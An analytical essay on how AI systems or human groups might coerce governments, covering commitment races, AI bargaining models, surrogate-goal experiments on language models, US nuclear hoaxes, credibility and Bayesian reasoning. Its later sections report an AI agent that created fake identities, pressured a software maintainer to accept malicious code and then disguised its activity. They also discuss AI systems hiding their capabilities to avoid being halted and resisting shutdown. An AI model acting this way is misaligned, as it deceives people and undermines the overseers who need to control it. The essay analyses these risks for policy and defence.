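Hammond and colleagues argue that a credible promise can make extortion easier. Ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data afterwards. They also suggest that people could use AI-controlled weapons for coercion more often if they could make credible threats tied to complicated demands.

The hacker's threat needs no commitment, because the data will stay locked if the hacker does nothing. The victim's main doubt is whether paying will help. Suppose the data are worth 1000, the victim has no backup, and S is 50 as before. If there is a 40% chance that the hacker will take the money and restore nothing, the victim will pay at most 550. If software guaranteed that payment would unlock the data, the victim would pay up to 950.

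Unlike a ransomware attacker, a coercer threatening mass casualties has to act to carry out the threat, so it must make the threat itself credible. A ransomware victim can also check at once that its data are back, while a government can never confirm that an attack will not come later. Software that works well for ransomware would therefore help much less with a promise not to use a weapon.

### The race to commit first

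In the threat game, whichever side binds itself first wins, so both sides have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could lead to disaster among agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent does not care whether the choice it faces is the result of someone else's malice. The post describes these agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reputation at stake.

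The outcome depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other's commitments, not the order in which they make them. An agent that commits early gains nothing if the other side also commits before hearing about it. But an agent that waits to learn more may find that the other side has already committed, leaving it to either concede or fight.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently because they use different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and their earlier commitments lock them into war. He answers the objection that intelligent systems would foresee this by arguing that the pressure to commit early would make them act before they had thought enough.

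Kokotajlo considers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He argues that AI systems could make more extreme commitments because they could change their own code. They may also be harder to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less. The point about reputation applies best to a single decisive bargain. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a major problem.

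His argument mainly concerns AI systems that face each other. A government is slower to commit, and many people do care how a choice came about, so they may refuse to reward a blackmailer even if refusing does them serious harm. A human terrorist group can also try to commit first, but it can't do anything equivalent to rewriting its own code.

#### When both sides are bound

The numbers from the threat game show why the race is dangerous.

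| | Target free to choose | Target bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer free to choose | No concession and no attack | No concession and no attack |
| Coercer bound to attack after refusal | Coercer gains 150, target loses 200 | Coercer loses 30, target loses 1000 |

If the coercer cannot tell whether the target has already bound itself, it compares a possible gain of 150 with a possible loss of 30. It does better by binding itself unless the chance that the target is already bound exceeds 83%. A target that keeps its commitment secret, or announces it unconvincingly, could therefore suffer an attack that a clearer commitment would have prevented.

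*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes such situations more broadly. It was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches ways to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. The model divides the interaction between two AI systems into two phases. In the first, each system can limit how it will bargain later, for example by committing never to accept less than half of a resource. It can also gather information, develop better ways of committing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments.

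The second phase begins once each system knows which single program the other has committed to. The systems then report their demands and what they will do if talks fail. They either reach an agreement or lock in conflicting demands and carry out their fallback plans, which might be to walk away or to fight.

The programs can be more flexible than a fixed demand. In DiGiovanni's example, a system demands everything if it can prove that the other system's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Unlike the standard theory of program equilibrium, the model does not assume that the systems choose at the same time or correctly predict each other's commitments. The systems can therefore end up in a fight that neither would have chosen if it had known what the other was doing.

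This could happen, for example, if commitments take time to check. In the center's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Their demands then total 120%, and neither can back down.

A system can also close its information channels to show that the other side's early commitment will not influence it. A government could try something similar by refusing to receive a coercer's messages. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because the other side might do the same. If an AI coercer had already bound itself to attack, missing the message would not help the government.

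The model omits much of what makes bargaining with terrorists hard. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, so it excludes the doubt about the weapon, represented by k. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni presents these assumptions as a starting point. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how two systems bound by their commitments could end up fighting than for predicting how a government would respond to a hidden AI coercer.

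### What the target could do in advance

A target can try to commit first by binding itself not to yield, as governments do when they announce that they will make no concessions to terrorists. In the threat game, this works if the coercer learns of the target's commitment before making its own. If the coercer commits anyway, the target loses 1000 instead of the 200 it would lose by yielding, so the policy is worthwhile only if it prevents more than four out of five such threats.

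Governments are also bad at binding themselves. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a constitution can serve as a program in the theory, since others can read it and it constrains the government. But a parliament can change a law, and a leader facing mass casualties might ignore it. An AI coercer that could bind itself more firmly than the government would have an advantage that human groups usually lack.

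#### Surrogate goals

Another approach leaves the target's willingness to concede unchanged but makes a failed bargain less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the market. Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead and would be just as likely to get what she wanted. If the agent refused and she burned it, Bob would lose nothing.

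Preventing the money from being burned is a surrogate goal. Under the compliance rule, the agent concedes as if L were still 1000, but a failed bargain causes no real loss. The scheme works only if the threatener believes the agent cares about the surrogate. The threatener also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the agent is somewhat less willing to yield to the harmful one.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could act on such a goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then corrected and filtered them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to each version.

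They tried four methods:

- **A prompt:** the model received instructions explaining surrogate goals and asking it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** the researchers trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three steps:** the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary version, and responded to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not know when responding that the original threat was harmless.
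- **Three steps with training:** a specially trained model did the translation.

Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 was an exception because it refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The researchers also checked whether models had become too concerned about burning money in general. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5% on average, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The prompt changed them by a little over 5% when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10% when they did not. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had smaller side effects.

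In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers changed the prompts to get more varied and sensible responses. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old. Most importantly, the experiment tested only the agent receiving the threat, not whether the agent making it would believe in the surrogate goal or use it.

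That decision would be a serious obstacle if the threat were one of mass casualties. The coercer might threaten to use up its only weapon harmlessly, in which case it would lose about as much as it would by attacking. The government would then have to concede as often as if lives were at stake, although it would normally welcome the weapon's destruction. Leaders could not make themselves fear losing the weapon as they would fear an attack, so they would probably have to let an AI agent decide whether to concede and convince the coercer that they would not overrule the agent. They would also have to explain to voters why they had made concessions to save a weapon aimed at them.

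DiGiovanni describes a related arrangement, in which both sides agree to simulate a war if bargaining fails and to accept the result. This too depends on each side trusting the other to honour an outcome it dislikes. Either arrangement could also lead a coercer to demand more, because it would have less to fear from a breakdown. To prevent this, each side might take part only if it could verify that the other's demands were no higher than they would be without the arrangement.

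DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers could accidentally rule them out, for instance by strictly prohibiting an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If DiGiovanni is right about the timing, a government that first considered a surrogate goal after receiving a threat might be too late.

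## Being believed: capability, identity and honesty

Even a perfectly binding commitment is useless to a coercer if the target thinks the coercer has no weapon. In the compliance rule, such doubt means a low k. With the other numbers from the human case, the largest demand the target would meet is 500k − 50. The target would therefore meet a demand of up to 200 when k is 0.5, and no demand when k is 0.1 or less.

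A government that receives a threat has to judge whether the weapon exists and whether the sender controls it, since the sender might have learned of a weapon that belongs to somebody else. If the government sees a 60% chance that the weapon exists, and a 50% chance that the sender controls it if it does, k is 0.3 and the largest demand is 100.

The government also has to settle whether the sender is an AI system. A person could pose as one to seem patient, unafraid of retaliation or impossible to find. A real weapon is equally deadly in either case, but an AI system that did not mind its own destruction might have a p of 0.9, while a person pretending to be one would still fear prison. A person who lies about being an AI is also probably more likely to be lying about the weapon.

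### Nuclear hoaxes in the United States

No public record exists of a government having to judge whether a threat from an AI system was credible. The nearest parallel is a long series of nuclear extortion attempts in the United States. Reed recounts one from 1970 in an article based on a 2012 talk. The mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a typed note on his windshield from someone who claimed to have hidden a nuclear device in the city and demanded money and safe passage out of the country. A second, handwritten note included a return address and a drawing of the device, which someone consulted as an expert thought roughly accurate. The address was an abandoned house where a 14-year-old boy sometimes mowed the lawn. His handwriting matched the note, but he had no bomb.

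In May 1974 an extortionist demanded $200,000 to prevent a nuclear explosion in Boston. The government sent scientists to search, but they and their equipment arrived at different airports, and they had no power drills to fit radiation detectors into their rented vans, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023). The threat was another hoax. Because of the confusion, the government created the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which drew on scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories.

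Counts of these threats differ because they cover different periods and define a threat differently:

- Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, reports that NEST evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents in those years and deployed for only a dozen.
- FAS's *A History of NEST*, a review of Richelson's book from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions his list of 103 extortion threats from 1970 to 1993.
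- Reed counts about 350 threats since 1970, including threats to attack reactors or spread radioactive material, and describes virtually all of them as hoaxes.
- The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported in the 1980s that the FBI had investigated more than 70 threats. It gave one exception to the run of hoaxes, a theft of uranium in 1979.

Sending a team to every threat would have been expensive, so officials tried to judge the messages first. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, lists this task among the "thorniest problems" of nuclear extortion. In 1977 two federal agencies funded a project in which weapons scientists and outside researchers worked on it together. Under the resulting programme, assessors judged whether the sender seemed determined enough to act, whether the claimed device was technically feasible, and whether the plan was practical. Reed writes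 that two teams assessed every threat so that each could check the other's conclusions. Murray Miron, a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, studied the wording of letters for clues about who wrote them.

Technical knowledge in a message made officials take it more seriously. In 1975 an extortionist demanded $30 million not to detonate a bomb in New York and enclosed a drawing that, according to a later description, suggested "more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics". The FBI left a fake ransom at the agreed place, but nobody collected it and the sender never wrote again. That November, someone signing as "Fision" claimed to have hidden a 20-kiloton device on Union Oil's property around Los Angeles. NEST searched the company's offices with detectors concealed in briefcases and found nothing. The FBI caught the sender, who went to prison.

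A drawing or a fluent technical letter would probably be weaker evidence today, because a hoaxer could use a language model to supply the physics and remove the habits of speech that Miron looked for. Reed's total averages about eight threats a year, few enough for two teams to study each one carefully, but software could send thousands in a day. These changes would make threats from both human groups and AI systems harder to assess.

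A government may also act on a threat it doubts. In October 2001 the CIA told President George W. Bush that a source, codenamed Dragonfire, had reported that terrorists might have a Soviet nuclear weapon and be taking it to New York. NEST and the FBI repeatedly searched a list of more than 900 places. They continued for almost four years without a single worrying reading, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Nobody had demanded anything. A coercer the government only half believed could cause a similar search and still receive no concession.

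### When proof helps the searchers

The uranium theft shows what a coercer can gain and lose by offering proof. In January 1979 the manager of a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina found a letter and a vial outside his office. The writer claimed to have stolen more than 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium from the plant. He demanded $100,000 and threatened to send more vials to newspapers and anti-nuclear groups if the company did not pay. Low-enriched uranium cannot produce a nuclear explosion, so he was threatening a scandal rather than mass death.

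The plant confirmed that the uranium was missing. Miron and NEST's scientists concluded that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. Investigators soon arrested an employee, who led them to the stolen cans in a nearby field.

A letter without a sample would have been less believable, but it would also have given investigators less to work with. A coercer with a weapon of mass destruction would probably face the same dilemma, because any evidence detailed enough to convince an expert may also show where the material came from, who could have handled it, or where to look.

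Suppose that proof raises k from 0.5 to 0.9 but also gives searchers a chance of finding and disabling the weapon before it can cause harm. As in the earlier examples, complying means giving up the search.

| What the coercer does | Largest demand the target would meet |
|---|---|
| Offers no proof | 200 |
| Offers proof that does not help the search | 400 |
| Offers proof that gives searchers a 20% chance | 292 |
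| Offers proof that gives searchers a 50% chance | 130 |

With these numbers, the coercer does better by offering no proof if the proof would give searchers more than a 37% chance of success. But a coercer that starts with k near zero needs to offer proof, because the target would otherwise refuse any demand.

Some weapons are easy to find but hard to disable. In August 1980, men pretending to deliver a copy machine left a bomb containing nearly 1,000 pounds of dynamite at Harvey's, a casino hotel near Lake Tahoe. The extortionist wanted $3 million for instructions on how to move it safely. Specialists studied the bomb for more than 30 hours, so there was little doubt that it was real. They set it off while trying to disable it, and the explosion demolished a large part of the building. Nobody was hurt, because the area had already been evacuated. Letting the target examine the weapon made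 k almost 1, but it also gave the target time to get people out, which greatly reduced L.

An AI system might survive the discovery of its weapon, but it would probably need people to prepare and deliver a sample. Investigators could trace those helpers much as they traced the plant employee, and a helper might know where the weapon was.

### Why words alone prove little

A coercer that cannot risk physical proof has to rely on words. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, do not bind the sender, and cannot be checked by the listener. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much these messages can convey when the two sides want different things.

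In a standard version of their model, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as the strength of its position, and every value is equally likely. The receiver reads the sender's message and tries to choose a response that matches the number. The sender wants the response to be higher than the true number by a fixed amount, b. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would exaggerate, so the receiver cannot trust them.

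Rough claims can still be believable if b is small. When b is 0.1, the sender can credibly report whether its number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then responds with the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders with lower numbers prefer 0.15 and those with higher numbers prefer 0.65, so none gains by lying. Once b reaches 0.25, even rough claims are not credible, and the receiver learns nothing from the message.

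Extortionists share even fewer interests with their targets. An extortionist wants the target to be certain that the weapon exists, whether or not it does, so those with a weapon and those without one would write the same letter. The claim alone therefore should not change k. This is as true of people as of AI systems, and officials therefore have good reason to look for details that a hoaxer would struggle to imitate.

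### Why skill at deception is a handicap

An AI coercer has an additional problem if the target thinks it could fake those details. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how serious this is. The target compares how often real and false threats produce such evidence, and also considers how common real threats are to begin with.

Suppose a target thinks there is a 1% chance that a sender claiming to be a capable AI system really has a weapon. Out of 10,000 such senders, 100 would have one. If 90% of those 100 give convincing proof, and 30% of the other 9,900 produce equally convincing fakes, there would be 90 genuine proofs and 2,970 fakes. Seeing convincing proof should therefore raise the target's estimate from 1% to only about 3%.

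If only 0.1% of fakes were equally convincing, there would be about 10 of them, and the target's belief would rise to 90%. Under the compliance rule, a target with a belief of 3% would refuse every demand, but at 90% it would meet a demand of up to 400. It would concede anything only if fewer than about 8% of fakes were that convincing.

Even if AI systems with a real weapon gave convincing proof every time, the target's belief would remain at about 3% if fakes still succeeded 30% of the time. The target would doubt an honest AI system because a dishonest one could produce the same evidence. A less skilled human group with the same weapon might be easier to believe, since the target would doubt its ability to forge the proof.

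The numbers are invented, but a starting belief of 1% is not unusually low given the US record. The accounts above describe one theft of nuclear material and no working nuclear bomb among hundreds of threats. An AI system might still deserve a different starting point from the people who made those threats.

A large enough threat can make up for weak belief. If L were 10,000, the target would meet a demand of up to about 100 even with k at 3%. But a hoaxer can claim a large L as easily as a small one, so a larger claim should make the target more suspicious. A government that always met demands when k was 3% would be giving in to hoaxers about 97% of the time.

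### Persuasion and deceit in practice

Skill at deception makes a coercer harder to believe only if the target takes that skill into account, and people may not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade nearly 7,000 participants.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

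In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they wrote. Across the first two experiments, their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how many of its claims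 were false.

These participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody was threatening them. Officials with expert advice might be harder to fool. The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after about ten months. That would help little in a standoff that lasted only days. Recognising the sender as a machine may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

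If the advantage comes mainly from volume, a government could reduce it by accepting only short messages at fixed intervals. It could also assign people who had no contact with the coercer to check its claims. Neither measure would protect the public if the coercer published its messages.

AI agents have also tried to deceive people outside persuasion experiments. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise with seven models. It gave them open internet access and disabled their developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

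In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

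AISI found no resulting harm and could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its intended limits, but agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The agent was seeking approval rather than making a threat, so the case is only indirect evidence about coercion.

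One AI system could pose as several independent witnesses. Suppose a target thinks there is a 1% chance that a weapon is real, and a witness's report is five times as likely if it is real as if it is not. Three independent reports would raise the target's belief to 56%. If one system had written all three, they should count as one report and raise it to only 5%. A target that could not tell these cases apart would have to discount genuine witnesses too.

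### The difficulty of measuring an AI's capabilities

The calculation also depends on the 1% starting belief, which a government would have to base on an estimate of what the AI system could do. Goldstein gives several reasons why that estimate is hard to make. Developers often measure AI systems with test questions, but there is no obvious way to convert a score into a chance of winning a conflict. Governments can study a human enemy's past wars and military spending, but no war between humans and AI systems has taken place. A system's plans emerge from training rather than from instructions that developers wrote, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may behave differently elsewhere. It may also make decisions much faster than people can, and it is hard to foresee how that would affect a conflict.

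Goldstein writes about the odds in a war, which depend on much more than whether one weapon exists. Still, officials who do not know what an AI system can do will also struggle to judge whether it could have acquired a weapon. Testing the developer's copy would not settle this, because the escaped system might since have gained equipment or human help.

Uncertainty would cause a disagreement only if the two sides were uncertain in different ways, and Goldstein thinks they probably would be. AI systems and people may analyse the same information differently, and the lack of reliable measurements makes it easier for both sides to bluff. He also expects some people to assume that AI systems will never be more than obedient servants. Officials who thought this would put k close to zero whatever the evidence.

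A hoaxer would find it hard to exploit such officials, but their disbelief would be dangerous if the weapon were real. If p is 0.6, a real coercer would carry out its threat more often than not after they refused.

### Evidence that does not depend on trust

An AI coercer could avoid many of these problems by offering evidence the target can check for itself. A 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Terrorists with nuclear weapons* (2005) also includes Schelling's claim that terrorists could prove they had a nuclear bomb without detonating it, but the quoted passage does not explain how.

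Some evidence can be checked without trusting the person who provides it. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or why. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, lets anyone check that two messages came from holders of the same key. Both are very hard to fake, but neither shows that a weapon exists.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
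|---|---|---|
| A physical sample | The sender had access to some of the material | Whether there is a finished weapon, and who controls it now |
| A demonstration of the weapon | The capability was real at that moment | Whether the sender can do it again |
| A solution to a very hard problem | The sender has unusual ability, or access to someone or something that does | Whether there is any weapon |
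| A digital signature | The same keyholder sent all the messages | Who the keyholder is, and whether there is any weapon |

A coercer could combine these, for instance by announcing a demonstration beforehand in a signed message. That would be much harder to fake than a letter, so the target's belief could approach the 90% in the second Bayes example. The coercer could still be a person with help from an AI system. Showing that particular software controlled the weapon would raise the same verification problems as any commitment in code, and the target could not learn the system's goals from any of this evidence.

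A demonstration would also use up some of the coercer's material and give searchers something to trace. If it killed anyone, it could make concessions politically harder, which raises S. An AI system might therefore be able to overcome its reputation for deceit, but it would have to accept many of the same risks as the thief in North Carolina.

### The advantages of a known human group

Established human groups have other ways of being believed. A group that has bombed a city several times has little need to prove it can do so again. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the IRA used recognised code words in telephone warnings, which helped the police tell its calls from hoaxes. Groups can also negotiate through intermediaries, such as clergy or a friendly government. Intermediaries may be able to confirm that a hostage is alive, and would damage their own reputations by knowingly passing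 on a lie.

Suppose a group's record gives the target a starting belief of 50% instead of 1%. The same evidence then has a very different effect.

| Sender | Starting belief | How often fakes are equally convincing | Belief after proof | Largest demand the target would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown AI system | 1% | 30% | 3% | None |
| Unknown AI system | 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 400 |
| Known human group | 50% | 30% | 75% | 325 |

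When evidence is easy to fake, the known group can obtain a large concession while the AI system gets nothing. An unknown human group would have much the same problem as the AI system, although the target might think the group is less skilled at faking evidence than the AI system.

A group's record of one kind of attack is also weak evidence that it can carry out another kind. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. It was clear who was making the claim, but no al-Qaeda nuclear weapon has ever been found.

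An AI system could also look for a human intermediary, such as a respected scientist willing to examine its evidence. But if the system was as persuasive as those in the experiments, the scientist might sincerely vouch for something false. The target would have more reason to trust an intermediary who had inspected the material than one who had only talked to the system.

The system's lack of a track record would matter most when it made its first threat. After a confirmed attack, the target would be much more likely to believe a later threat of the same kind, provided it could tell that the threat came from the same system.

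## Unclear goals and whether complying would help

A target that is sure the weapon exists may still refuse if it doubts that the coercer will hold back after getting what it asked for. The compliance rule represents this doubt as q, the chance that the harm comes even after compliance. In the human case q is 0.1, and if it rose to 0.5 the target would refuse every costly demand. A coercer that cannot control its own members has a high q whatever it intends. Even with that control, q may be high if the target doesn't know what the coercer ultimately wants.

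### How often terrorism wins concessions

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) tried to measure how often terrorist groups get what they want. He listed the 42 stated policy objectives of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, and found that the groups had achieved three of them, or 7%. Hezbollah achieved two, driving multinational peacekeepers out of Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli forces out of southern Lebanon in 2000. The Tamil Tigers achieved the third by winning control of coastal areas of Sri Lanka.

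Abrahms tried to make the test generous to the groups by counting partial successes as successes and crediting terrorism even where something else, such as a peace process, might have helped. He counted "limited" successes as neither successes nor failures. Counting them as successes would raise the success rate to 17%. Economic sanctions, which most scholars consider a weak tool, worked 34% of the time in the study he treats as most authoritative.

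| What the group wanted | Objectives | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, either to end an occupation or to win self-rule | 8 | 3 |
| To destroy the target state or transform its political system | 22 | 0 |
| Other or unclear aims | 12 | 0 |

Groups with territorial aims did best, but even they usually failed. Abrahms found that a group's choice of targets predicted its success better than its aims did. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military and diplomatic targets achieved none of their objectives.

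Other scholars count success differently. According to Abrahms (2012), political scientists including Pape, Kydd and Walter came to believe around the turn of the century that terrorism often wins major concessions, but several later studies contradicted this. Pape counts six of eleven suicide campaigns as successes, including those followed by Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 and its release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 1997. Abrahms replies that the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167% over the period of the withdrawals, and argues that these campaigns won tactical victories without achieving their main aims. He adds that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted just three countries.

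Pape's broader measure may suit a coercer that wants one specific concession and would stop once it got it. Abrahms also left out campaigns meant only to obtain prisoners or money, so the 7% success rate does not measure how often hostage-takers collect a ransom. His list covers groups still active in 2001, so it omits any that had already won and disbanded.

### What targets infer from attacks

Abrahms explains the failures with a theory from social psychology. Edward Jones, who developed it, argued that people infer someone's goal from the effects of their action. In his example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. Similarly, a country whose citizens have died in an attack may conclude that the attackers want to destroy its society, whatever their stated demands, and so see little point in conceding.

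Russia is one of his three case studies. During the first Chechen war, from 1994 to 1996, Russians generally thought the Chechens wanted independence, and they preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. In September 1999, bombs in three apartment buildings killed 229 civilians. Nobody has definitively established who planted them, but most Russians blamed the Chechens. Polls then found that only 15% of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence, and the two-to-one preference reversed. 71% still liked the idea of trading land for peace, but a majority no longer trusted the Chechens to keep such a deal, most often because of the terrorist acts.

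The case fits the theory, but the bombings were not the only influence on opinion. Vladimir Putin, who became president during the second war, also encouraged the harsher view. A rival explanation for the wider pattern is that weak groups may attack civilians because soldiers are harder to reach. Their weakness could then explain both their choice of victims and their failure.

*The Credibility Paradox*, a later paper by Abrahms that Schneier quotes in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic* (2013), describes the puzzle this creates for bargaining theory. Violence should win concessions because it makes threats credible, and terrorism should be more credible than milder tactics. Under the compliance rule this is not a paradox, because an attack can raise both p and q.

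Strong states have a similar problem. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that they succeed in only about a third of their attempts at coercion, and argues that targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they comply. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, which includes a survey experiment about an imaginary dispute between the United States and China, argues that greater power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less believable. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. The more capable an AI system seemed, the more it would need such a reputation, but it would have none when making its first threat.

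### What an AI system's demands would reveal

Abrahms relied on what groups said they wanted because he considers stated objectives a generally reliable guide to real ones. But the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, for example, have contradicted themselves about whether they want to destroy Israel or create a Palestinian state beside it. Individuals can hide their aims for longer. In the interview with Shulman, Patel describes how Lyndon Johnson spent decades persuading conservative Southern politicians that he was their ally. They promoted and funded him, and as president he did the opposite of what they had expected.

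A government could try to learn a human group's goals by questioning its former members and supporters or reading its old publications. But even the developers of an AI system may not know its goals because, as Goldstein explains, they emerge from training and may not be the ones the developers intended.

People could not infer the system's goals from its demands either, because many different goals call for the same first steps, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, gives the usual examples of acquiring resources, avoiding shutdown and improving one's own abilities, which help with almost any goal. A blogger writing as arcaderhetoric, in *Extinction Attacks*, imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips or calculate the digits of pi. Either goal would give the system a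 reason to stop people from switching it off, and so would the goal of merely finishing a harmless research project.

Suppose an AI coercer is one of two types. A system with limited aims harms people after they comply 5% of the time, perhaps through an error. A system with unlimited aims does so 90% of the time, because people are still in its way. If the target thinks the two types are equally likely, q is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475. The other terms in the table are the same as in the human case.

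| Target's belief that the aims are limited | q | Largest demand the target would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.135 | 183 |
| 75% | 0.263 | 119 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 13 |
| 25% | 0.688 | None |

If the odds are nine to one that the AI system's aims are limited, it does almost as well as the human group. If the odds are even, it gets almost nothing, although half of such systems would nearly always keep their word.

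A system with limited aims cannot prove that they are limited by asking for little, because a system with unlimited aims could start with the same small demand. Evidence helps distinguish the two only if one is more likely than the other to produce it. Mohseni applies this reasoning to AI systems that hide how capable they are. If people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, and hiding has few enough drawbacks, a system that shares human values has the same reason to hide as one that does not. People who discovered the deception would then learn nothing about the system's values.

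An attack could make the target less sure that the system's aims are limited. Suppose the target starts out 90% sure of this, and that a system with unlimited aims is three times as likely to attack civilians to prove its power. After such an attack, the target is only 75% sure. If nothing else changed, the largest demand the target would meet would fall from 183 to 119. To gain from the attack, the system would have to raise p from 0.6 to more than about 0.73.

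The attack might also remove the target's doubt that the weapon exists. If k rose from 0.5 to 1, the largest demand would be about 288 even with p unchanged. The groups Abrahms studied were mostly well known, so governments probably learned little from their attacks about what the groups could do. An unknown AI system would have more to gain from a first attack than those groups' record suggests, unless the deaths made concessions politically impossible.

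If a system never attacked, the target would have no deaths from which to infer its aims. But a threat to kill large numbers of civilians might itself suggest extreme aims, and Abrahms's theory does not cover threats that nobody carries out.

### Demands that make the coercer stronger

Even a coercer that intends to keep its word now may behave differently once it is stronger. In Goldstein's two-round version of the bargain, a side that grows stronger after the first round can demand better terms in the second, so the side growing weaker may prefer to fight early.

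Goldstein expects such shifts to favour AI systems even if nobody concedes anything. Systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help develop their successors.

A concession can also cause the shift in power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, where whichever side held the high ground would have a decisive advantage. Giving an AI system the right to improve itself would be similar. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would give the system a limited increase in power.

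Compare a ransom of 40 with a transfer of computing power worth 40 to the target. In the human case, the target would meet a demand of up to 200, so it would agree to either if it considered only this year. But suppose the coercer will return next year whatever happens now, and demand the most the target would agree to.

- **After the ransom:** the threatened loss is still 1000, and the target can expect to lose 300 next year.
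- **After the transfer:** the coercer uses the computing power to develop a worse weapon, the threatened loss rises to 1800, and the target can expect to lose 540 next year.

The transfer therefore costs the target 40 + 240 = 280 in total, and the target refuses it. If the coercer had only an even chance of returning, the expected cost would be 40 + 120 = 160, and the target would agree.

Goldstein also cites Fearon's 1996 argument that rational parties may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. A target could hand over computing power in ten instalments and stop if the AI system broke its word. The target would lose 28 with each instalment in this example, so no single mistake would be disastrous. But it could agree to every instalment and end up making a concession it would have refused as a whole. Instalments offer little protection against sudden jumps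 in ability, because a single one might make the system strong enough to take the rest.

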